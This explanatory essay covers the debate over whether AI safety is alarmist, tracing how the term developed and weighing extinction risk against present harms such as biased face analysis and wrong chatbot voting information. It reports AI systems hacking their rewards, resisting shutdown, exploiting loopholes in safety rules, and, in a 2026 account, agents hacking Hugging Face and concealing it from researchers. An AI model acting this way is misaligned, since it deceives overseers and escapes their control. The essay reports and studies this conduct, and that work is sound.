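# Is "AI safety" alarmist? The dispute over what the term means and which harms it covers

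## How "AI safety" came to mean different things

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Some people use the term for every such harm, from a driverless car that hits a pedestrian to a chatbot that spreads falsehoods. Others use it mainly for catastrophes, above all the possibility that AI systems far more capable than people might kill everyone. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the wide use the Safety Conception and the narrow one the Catastrophic Conception. Critics who call AI safety "alarmist" usually have the narrow use in mind, since hardly anyone objects to preventing car accidents on those grounds.

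### Four terms

Everyday technical work in AI safety can look mundane. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example. If its designers reward the robot only for getting a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, because its objective gives no weight to the vase. Penalising the robot for every change to the room makes things worse, since it would then resist changes that other people make. A better penalty compares the room after the robot has acted with how the room would have been if the robot had stayed passive. But passivity is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying something heavy may do more damage than one that keeps going.

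An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that also covers disasters humanity would survive, such as a plague that killed a hundred million people. Because of existential risk, researchers study problems such as whether an AI system would resist shutdown. A system pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone switches it off, so a capable enough system might have reason to prevent this. Researchers have tried to design objectives that remove that reason.

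Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows why this is a separate job from making a system capable. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who has long worked on existential risk, recalls in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that users couldn't simply tell it to translate a word. They could, however, type a list pairing English names of fruit with French ones, end it with "apple", and expect "pomme" in return. GPT-3 could already translate, but developers had to train it further before it would follow instructions.

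AI ethics is the research community focused on fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI systems already in use. A typical project is an audit, which checks whether software on the market works equally well for different groups of people.

### From early warnings to "Concrete Problems"

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in 1949 that each degree of independence people give a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the present safety field to two later writers, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in all areas. Yudkowsky at first called the kind of system he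 wanted "friendly". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, introduced the term "AI safety engineering" at a conference in 2011. He listed failures that AI systems had already had and argued that such failures would become more frequent and more serious as the systems improved, so the term already covered both present and future harms.

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking voiced similar fears. In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, gathered researchers in Puerto Rico and circulated an open letter. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. The signatories praised what AI might do for humanity, asked for research on how to gain the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and wanted systems that "do what we want them to do".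 The words "safety" and "extinction" do not appear in the letter. A longer accompanying document covered driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and lost jobs, and ended with the possibility of people losing control of superintelligent machines.

The letter was mild because Max Tegmark, who circulated it, was looking for common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people such as Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought one-sided press coverage of the supposed danger was maligning the field. He found it, and the signatories included the three founders of DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hawking and Musk. More than 11,000 people eventually signed. The letter's supporters presented it as informative and not alarmist, so they evidently expected to be accused of alarmism.

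The publicity around the open letter introduced the word "safety". Musk gave $10 million for research grants a few days later. According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, he said he had signed because "AI safety is important". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the announcement by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), divided the signatories into AI scientists and "AI safety researchers". The three people it named as safety researchers were Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of Yudkowsky's institute. At CSER, at least, an "AI safety researcher" in January 2015 meant someone who worried about superintelligence.

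Eighteen months later Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, shifted the term's emphasis by equating AI safety with reducing the risk of accidents. They defined an accident as a case in which a system built for a task its designer had in mind "produced harmful and unexpected results". Their five problems were side effects, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase; reward hacking, such as a robot rewarded for seeing no mess switching off its camera; oversight of tasks that are impractical for people to check often; exploration that does damage, such as trying a wet mop on an electrical socket; and behaviour in surroundings unlike those of training. They wrote that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" of superintelligence to discuss such problems, and that doing so could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Their closing survey of neighbouring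 work listed Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes under "Futurist Community". It also included privacy and fairness, as related problems of "both urgency and great promise".

Roytburg and Miller read "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as a technical version of the philosophers' fears, and connect its discussion of side effects to Bostrom's story of an AI that wrecks the world while making paperclips. Krueger sees the broader adoption of the term "AI safety" around 2015 as an effort to make work on existential risk respectable by grouping it with work on problems like self-driving car crashes. The paper's text fits a less calculating explanation, since its authors wrote that they expected the same methods to help with both short-term and long-term risks. Some of them certainly cared about the long term. Paul Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, and in 2023 Dario Amodei and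 John Schulman signed a public warning about extinction. But these facts don't establish why they used the word "safety" in 2016.

### How "safety" and "alignment" changed places

Once "safety" included car crashes, people whose concern was extinction needed a narrower word. According to Krueger, they adopted "alignment", a term coined for the hard technical core of their problem, which was how to build a system that people can trust with power because its goals match theirs. He noted in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual name for technical work on existential risk, and that "AI alignment" had become more popular and more specific to that work. At the time, "alignment" was the term with strange associations, because many AI researchers thought it silly to speak of a program's goals at all.

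GPT-3 and its successors reversed the associations of "alignment" and "safety". Companies could not sell a model that ignored instructions, so alignment became a practical matter, and researchers with no interest in extinction began to use the word for getting language models to do as users ask. "Safety" drifted back to its narrow sense. Krueger reports that a researcher recently told him of working on alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", and he thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

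This account is one insider's memory, unsupported by usage counts, and the label in the Cambridge announcement suggests that "safety" had its narrow sense before anyone broadened it. It does explain why two people can agree that a model is "aligned" and mean different things. Krueger separates intent alignment, where the system behaves as its users intend, from value alignment, where it acts on values close enough to theirs that they could hand over control. He also argues in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that neither kind of alignment is enough for safety, because developers still have to find out whether they have succeeded, and a system faithfully aligned with a company that cares only for profit could do a great deal of harm.

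### AI ethics and the audit of working systems

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formation of AI ethics and AI safety as fields to the mid-2010s, when AI was coming into practical use, though both have older roots in the ethics of technology and the engineering study of accidents. The two main AI ethics conferences began in 2018, one on fairness, accountability and transparency (now called FAccT) and the other on AI, ethics and society (AIES).

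*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is a good example of the method. It tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries were chosen for their wide range of skin colour and high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, even though the steady poses and even lighting made the portraits easy to classify. Two existing test sets examined in the paper were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned people, so a good average score on them could hide the failure.

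Buolamwini and Gebru cared about this because American police forces were already searching face databases covering at least 117 million people, and a confident mistake could put an innocent person under suspicion. Their audit is direct evidence that companies were selling products that worked much worse for some customers than for others, but only indirect evidence about wrongful accusation, because it tested guesses about sex and not the matching of faces to names.

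Researchers from this tradition also claimed the word "safety". Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper whose references stop at 2020, compared the 2016 list of problems with real failures. One was the crash in March 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Journalists concentrated on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Federal investigators found that Uber's managers could check whether the test drivers were watching the road but rarely did, and they attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture". A definition of accidents that starts from the designer's intentions doesn't easily cover such a case. It is even less suited to harms that a company foresees and accepts because they fall on other people, such as the poorly paid workers who label distressing images.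 Raji and Dobbe did not object to the aim of making AI safe, but they wanted a broader idea of safety.

According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas saw a community that "at times appeared somewhat divided" between "near-term" concerns such as facial recognition and "long-term" ones about far more capable systems. They argued for cooperation and warned that the actual disagreements did not fit neatly under those two labels. Krueger also dislikes the labels, because they imply that the existential danger is a long way off.

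### Spring 2023

The split became public within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4. In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It asked developers to use the pause to develop shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. It also called for new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at first, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. Bengio also signed, and the total later passed 31,000.

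The letter drew on both literatures. It asked whether people should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and whether they should risk losing control of their civilisation. Its first footnote cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of ever-larger language models.

*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) objected to the letter, which had cited their paper. It agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". It blamed longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI is doing now. The harms it listed were the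 exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Its claim that the letter "addresses none" of these is a little too strong, since the letter raises concerns about propaganda and objects to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders". The letter does not mention the exploitation of workers or the theft of data. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

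The Center for AI Safety published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, two months later, on 30 May 2023. Krueger had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree to one. The statement declares that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no policy and gives no date or probability. The organisers wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about, and to let experts who took them seriously see how many others did. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatures on the day. Hinton and Bengio signed, and this time the chief executives of the leading AI companies did too, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders from Meta,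 where LeCun worked, had not signed. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and asked governments to confront the threat to human existence as well.

Within eight years, many of the 2015 signatories had gone from warning of "pitfalls" to warning of "extinction". Governments adopted the word "safety" in November 2023, when its narrow sense was most prominent, using it at the Bletchley Park summit and in the names of the first national safety institutes.

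The depth of the rivalry among researchers is harder to judge than the exchange of statements suggests. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their keywords and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp, but 51% of authors with at least two papers in the set had used keywords from both fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to classify some 3,500 papers by their attitude to the other field. It put 95.4% under "disengagement", but its scoring gives the lowest mark for engagement to any paper that never mentions the other field, and a study of bias in lending may have no reason to discuss superintelligence. Only 32 papers attacked the other camp outright, and the feud of 2023 took place mostly in open letters and the press.

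### Three charges in one word

"Alarmist" can carry three accusations, and people who use the word often do not say which they mean. The simplest is that people who warn about AI overstate the odds of disaster. The signatories of the May 2023 statement gave no number, so a critic has to dispute either their ranking of AI with pandemics and nuclear war or the forecasts and technical arguments that other people offer for that ranking. Those arguments concern how capable AI will become, whether it would act against its makers, and whether anyone could stop it.

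Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in twenty can still object to how much attention that risk gets. They may argue that nobody yet knows how to lower it, while wrongful arrests and underpaid labellers are problems with known remedies. This objection usually rests on the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Hendrycks evidently doubts it, since he asked for action on both. Evidence about what people read, fund and legislate can help test the hypothesis even if the likelihood of extinction remains unsettled.

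Critics also question the motives behind these warnings. Mitchell told Reuters that the pause letter's priorities benefit the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, to which the Musk Foundation is a major donor. The executives who signed the Statement on AI Risk in May sell the technology they warned about, and they might gain if the public thought it immensely powerful or if new rules kept out competitors. Gebru and colleagues suspect ideology more than commercial interest. Proof of a bad motive would not change the size of the danger, because people who profit from a warning can still be right. But it would be a reason to give less weight to their word alone, and the Statement depends entirely on its signatories' word because it is a single sentence with no argument.

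## The case for putting catastrophe first

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 gave no reasons for ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but some signatories have explained theirs elsewhere. They argue that AI systems keep getting more capable, that people may lose control of the most capable ones, and that nobody could reverse such a loss. Governments would therefore have to prepare before the danger arrived.

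Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), invited readers to put their own numbers on the argument. He asked for the probabilities of four statements, each on the assumption that regulation stays roughly as it is:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, somebody will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
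- C: if A is true, somebody will set one up so that it acts on its own and pursues dangerous goals, such as its own survival.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us anyway.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)),

where the square bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Someone who gives A, B and C even odds, and trusts the defences nine times in ten, gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.1, or a little under 4%. Someone who thinks the whole idea is nonsense has to say which factor is close to zero.

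### Capability and control

Bengio used to expect superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he cut that to 5 to 20 years, and he admits that he and most of his colleagues had thought ChatGPT's abilities were decades away. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he argued that a system wouldn't have to beat people at everything to be dangerous, because matching the best AI researchers would be enough. A company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of such a system at once, and the copies could speed up work on their own successors.

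Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports an example that Hinton gave in September 2026, of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, while a "really smart" one would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to have a better world to live in. More intelligence helps here, but Hinton still sees a risk of losing control, because a system can understand what people meant without having been trained to pursue it. At present, he says, the main concern of these systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", and taking control away from people is often a good way to achieve a goal.

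Bengio explains the same problem in terms of contracts. Suppose a developer gives a system a goal and a written safety rule. If the system can't easily reach the goal within the rule, it will look for readings of the rule that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose, as a company's lawyers do with the law. The ability that makes a system more useful also makes it better at finding these loopholes.

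None of this requires malice. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of gorillas, which people are driving towards extinction as a side effect of pursuing other things, such as profit. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, are much more certain than the others. Their 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean that literally for any superintelligence built with methods like today's.

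Events in 2026 gave the argument evidence beyond thought experiments. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents mounted a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had instructions to find out how to exploit a software flaw, and they hid what they had done from researchers. In September OpenAI disclosed more hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. Bengio suggested in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that training by trial and error could explain such behaviour. Developers reward a system for completing tasks and for pleasing human raters, and since raters can be fooled, the training may reward fooling them. Staying in operation and gaining control also help with almost any task. He uses words like "seek" as shorthand for this mechanism, without implying consciousness. If his hypothesis is right, such behaviour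 could become more severe as the systems improve.

The incidents are good evidence that developers can't reliably contain the systems they already have, but weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because people found out what had happened and could respond.

### No second attempt

People usually make machines safe by studying what went wrong. After the Uber crash in Tempe, federal investigators could examine the company's safety culture and recommend changes. After a permanent loss of control, nobody could do that. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", said in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

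Bengio argued in 2023 that governments can require licences, tests and reports without knowing what form a future AI system will take. He says he once shared the usual objection to preparing early, that nobody could have written aviation safety rules before the Wright brothers flew, but he argued that a technology with over 100 million users was well past that stage. Laws and treaties also take years or decades to put in place, so a government that waited until it knew when such a system would arrive would probably act too late.

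By September 2026 Hinton was telling reporters that Congress might have one year left. He welcomed the AI companies' support for slowing down but thought it insufficient, and he wanted independent evaluators to test models, much as the FDA oversees medicines. Bengio went further that month in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), calling for licences, compulsory liability insurance, and a requirement that developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to release.

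### Price's principle

Someone can accept all four steps and still think the catastrophe probably won't happen. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that this is no reason to set it aside, because the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He thinks people forget this principle because it has no slogan as handy as "correlation is not causation", so he offers "big bang, low bar".

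Price states the principle in words, but it also works as a threshold. Let p be the probability of the disaster, L the size of the loss and C the cost of attending to the risk. Then people may ignore the risk only if

p × L < C, or equivalently p < C / L.

Suppose a research programme costs as much as saving 1,000 lives by other means, and the disaster it aims to prevent would kill all eight billion people alive. The programme would save more lives on average than the alternative if it cut the probability of disaster by more than 1,000 divided by eight billion, or one in eight million. This calculation leaves out future generations. Gebru and colleagues blamed longtermism for the pause letter, but someone who cares only about people now living can reach the same conclusion as a longtermist.

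The answer depends heavily on what "attending" involves. If it meant halting AI development, and the halt prevented medical advances that would have saved 100 million people, the threshold would rise to one in eighty. These figures also apply only if the effort removes the risk completely. If it removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold is ten times higher. It is therefore easy to argue from Price's principle for research and independent testing, but much harder to argue for a moratorium. Bengio writes, however, that it may be worth finding the cure for cancer "a bit later" in exchange for control over the risks.

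Drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, Price also argues that the burden of proof falls on whoever risks the worse mistake. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is would be far worse. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price accepts that there are major figures on both sides of the AI debate, but he thinks those who want to dismiss the danger need much stronger evidence than those who want it investigated.

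His cautionary tale is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that the seals might fail. On the eve of the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against launching. Thiokol's managers at first backed them, but overruled them after NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the risk at about one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate close to the engineers' estimate.

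### The aviation sum

Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide to how low the risk from AI should be. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. If three flights a year end in a serious accident, the rate is about one in twelve million, which Price rounds to one in ten million. He calls this "a very crude upper bound" on the risk people should accept from a technology that could end the species.

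The probabilities that experts give for AI are far higher. Bengio cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%, which is 500,000 times the aviation rate. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of a talk by Hinton, reports his estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophic outcomes within twenty years, which is two million times the aviation rate. Fortune (2025) reported that Bengio called even a 1% chance of extinction "not acceptable", which is still 100,000 times the chance Price would allow.

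These multiples overstate the gap, because the aviation figure is a risk per flight and the others cover years or decades. Someone who takes ten flights a year runs an annual risk of about one in a million. Hinton's 20% over twenty years works out at about 1.1% a year, which is some 11,000 times as high. That gap is much smaller than the earlier multiples suggest, but still very large.

Aviation's safety record also comes from a century of crashes, each of which taught engineers something. If the argument about irreversibility is right, AI developers would have to reach the same standard without such accidents to learn from. Price doesn't say how anyone could show that the risk from a machine nobody has built is as low as one in ten million, and it is hard to see how they could. Requiring developers to meet his figure before release would probably amount to banning the technology, so the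 figure makes more sense as a reason to start investigating the risk.

### Pascal's mugging

A principle that gives such weight to unlikely disasters may justify too much. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story by Bostrom in which a mugger offers Pascal a fantastic reward tomorrow in return for his wallet today. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Similarly, anyone could argue for stopping a technology by inventing a terrible enough consequence. A *Challenger* manager was making a version of this complaint when he asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch.

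Price grants that the objection is reasonable, and his general defence is to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. His simpler reply for AI is that the stated probabilities are "very far from tiny". Bengio says the same about the 5% figure, and adds that the argument doesn't need an infinite loss, since many finite disasters on the way to superintelligence would be bad enough to justify precautions.

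This answers the objection only if the risk estimates are reliable. Price supports them with a 2021 survey of people who were already working on long-term AI risk, and few people choose that career if they think the risk is one in ten million. Bengio's survey is better because it covered AI researchers in general, but knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone an expert in forecasting catastrophes.

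### If the probabilities are unreliable

Bengio concedes that nobody has a quantitative model of the risk comparable to climate models. He trusts the surveys about as much as economists' long-term predictions, and he doesn't think they can settle policy on their own. Price replies that unreliable numbers are normal in risk management. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

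Expert judgement can change quickly. Goldman (2026) reported in January that Bengio's new research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin". RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reports that he said in September that humanity was "losing control" of the technology. The two remarks are compatible, since he can believe that a technical solution exists and that companies aren't using it. But anyone who had turned each remark into a percentage would have got two very different numbers.

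If the researchers' 5% is too high by a factor of a thousand, the true figure is one in 20,000, which is still well above Price's bar for paying attention. To argue that people should ignore the risk, a sceptic needs a positive reason to believe that the danger is extremely small, such as an argument that superintelligence is impossible or that controlling it will be easy. Pointing out that the estimates are guesswork isn't enough. Bengio similarly distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain". When a scenario is plausible but its details are unclear, he thinks people should invest in clarifying them.

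Uncertainty can also favour the sceptic in a subtler way. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that standard methods of uncertainty analysis make low-risk worlds more likely than people had believed. Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe requires three independent steps, and for each one we don't know whether its probability is 90% or 10%, with both equally likely. The average for each step is 50%, so the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But that average comes mostly from the one case in eight where all three probabilities are high and the risk is 73%. In half the cases, the risk is below 1%.

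The average is the right figure to use in Price's inequality, and it hasn't changed, so the risk is still high enough to satisfy it. But the sensible response has changed. If we are probably in a fairly safe world but might be in a terrible one, it is worth devoting a lot of resources to finding out which, and it would be rash to adopt the most drastic measures before trying. The example also assumes the steps are independent. If one underlying fact, such as how hard alignment is, makes several of them likely together, the low-risk cases become less common.

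Overreaction could itself be a catastrophe. In his FAQ, Bengio takes seriously the worry that fear of extinction might lead governments to put every keyboard under surveillance. He replies that protecting democracy is part of reducing the risk, because authoritarian rulers lack the checks that prevent terrible decisions. That may be true, but it means that the "big bang" can appear on both sides of Price's inequality. Price's asymmetry between the two kinds of error is clear for research and testing, but much less clear for measures that would give governments great power over computing.

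### What they say about present harms

Price's principle is that people shouldn't ignore a danger. Those who warn of extinction disagree about whether to go further and put that danger first. The Center for AI Safety's statement didn't compare extinction with bias or misinformation.

In May 2023, just after leaving Google, Hinton told CNN that the concerns of Gebru and other critics who had left the company before him "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. The following month, The Logic reported, he acknowledged that bias and discrimination were current harms of AI but called them "relatively easy to fix compared to all the other things". He reasoned that developers don't need a completely unbiased system, only one that is significantly less biased than whatever it replaces.

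Taken literally, the first remark is hard to dispute, since discrimination won't kill everyone. The second is more open to challenge. An engineer can measure a face-analysis program's error rate on darker-skinned women and try to reduce it. But Gebru and colleagues also complained about exploited workers, stolen data and concentrated power, which a less biased program wouldn't address. Even where a technical fix exists, someone has to make the company apply it.

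Tegmark ranks the two kinds of harm similarly. He agrees that AI already harms marginalised groups, but says that focusing only on those harms would be like ignoring climate change because a hurricane is coming this year. In a 2023 essay he argued that superintelligence could make all other problems moot. That is true if superintelligence kills everyone, but it doesn't help decide how to divide money and effort while nobody knows whether it will, because that also depends on how much good each extra dollar or law would do.

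Bengio mostly refuses to rank catastrophic risks against present harms. He worked on the social effects of AI for years before he turned to catastrophic risks, and he says that threats to democracy and human rights deserve much more attention than they get. When people asked him to stop discussing catastrophic risks because it would "suck all the air out of the room", he answered that nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of campaigns against child labour. He also believes that publicity about extinction has sped up regulation and so helped with present harms, a claim that researchers can test.

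His main argument for treating the two together is practical. Regulators need audits, testing, monitoring and oversight for both, and the same companies lobby against all of it, so he thinks the two camps should unite. Price agrees that good regulation has to deal with both. He adds, citing Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, that choices made about a technology now can limit what people can do about it later.

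Some measures against catastrophe would also address present harms, but others would not. A duty to report incidents or open systems to outside auditors could expose a discriminatory lending program as well as an agent that escapes its test environment. A licence that applied only to the most powerful systems would not have covered the three face-analysis programs that Buolamwini and Gebru tested. Proving that a model can't escape human control would not raise the pay of the people who label its data.

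## The case that talk of extinction hides present harms

In June 2023, a month after the Statement on AI Risk, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and asked for discussion of "actual risks" instead (quoted in Price and Connelly, 2023, *Nature and the Machines*). Two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), had made the same complaint in May, writing that the risks of AI were "real and here now, not in a science fiction future".

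Critics who say that talk of extinction hides present harms are usually making several claims, and some of these could be true even if others are false. They say that researchers have documented present harms, whereas extinction is conjecture. They say that the word "humanity" hides the particular people AI is hurting now, and that a company can call a system "safe" even when it treats people unjustly. Some add that the fear of extinction comes from a disreputable intellectual tradition.

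### Evidence and conjecture

In a *Scientific American* article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2024) argued that the real threat from AI is the harm it already causes, and they called the danger to humanity "imagined". Their examples were wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers out of wages. Hanna directs research at DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, and Bender is a linguist who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots".

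Hanna and Bender also want policy to follow research that other people can check. They complained that much writing about powerful AI comes from companies that keep their data secret. OpenAI, for instance, had claimed that its model GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, but outsiders could not see those data, so they could not tell whether the model had worked out an answer or repeated one from the data. Hanna and Bender called such publications "junk science" and objected to "AI doomers" citing them.

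That was a fair complaint about GPT-4. But they also compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" with no ability to reason. That description is out of date, since in July 2026 OpenAI's agents found their own way into Hugging Face's systems. The rest of their article doesn't need this premise, because a hiring program can discriminate whether or not it can reason.

"Imagined" is also too strong. The engineers who warned NASA about *Challenger* were right about a disaster that had not yet happened. Still, evidence about present harms has an advantage, because people can observe the harm and measure it again after an attempted fix to see whether the fix worked.

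### Asking a chatbot how to vote

A good example is a test that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Researchers put questions about every candidate in 63 close races to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. They took the wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what people actually type.

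Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reported that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or out of date. Of all the answers, 5.9% contained an error that could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. In a case described in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so someone who relied on them could have lost their vote without learning why.

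NPR's report on the test, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), included Anthropic's objection that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Anthropic wrote in *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) that its safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources. It also disclosed that more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, so even a modest error rate could affect a lot of people.

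The researchers counted bad answers, so the 5.9% figure does not measure how many people failed to vote because of them. But anyone with a list of the correct deadlines can confirm that the errors are real.

The same project also found bias against Spanish speakers. From September, the researchers asked four of the questions in both Spanish and English in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. They got a refusal, an error or no answer for 32% of the questions in Spanish, against 14% in English. When the Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish. Four questions in three states are a small sample, and a refusal is better than a wrong date. Even so, a Spanish speaker was more than twice as likely as an English speaker to get no usable answer. An overall accuracy score would hide this gap, just as good average scores hid the failures of face-analysis programs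 on darker-skinned women.

### Worrying about two things

Good evidence of present harms doesn't show that they should come first. *Nature*'s editors needed a further argument for that, and *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the Statement on AI Risk, had already offered one. It argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. When the statement appeared, a pandemic was still going on and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. The reply adds that if the signatories really believed current AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres at once and handed everything over to governments.

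The executives did not do this, and the criticism remains hard for them to answer. It is less of a problem for other signatories. Work on a distant danger can be urgent if the remedy takes years to prepare, which is why Bengio wanted legislators to start early. Some signatories, including Hinton, no longer think the danger is distant.

Price and the historian Matthew Connelly thought that *Nature*'s editors had "absurdly" assumed that people can't worry about two things at once. They also saw links between the two kinds of risk. If addictive apps are worsening a mental health crisis, for example, they make it harder for a society to deal with every other threat. Conversely, people who studied the newest language models for signs of serious danger noticed a present risk, that criminals might use them to help make weapons of mass destruction. Brauner and Chan, two doctoral students working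 on AI safety, made a similar case that summer in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

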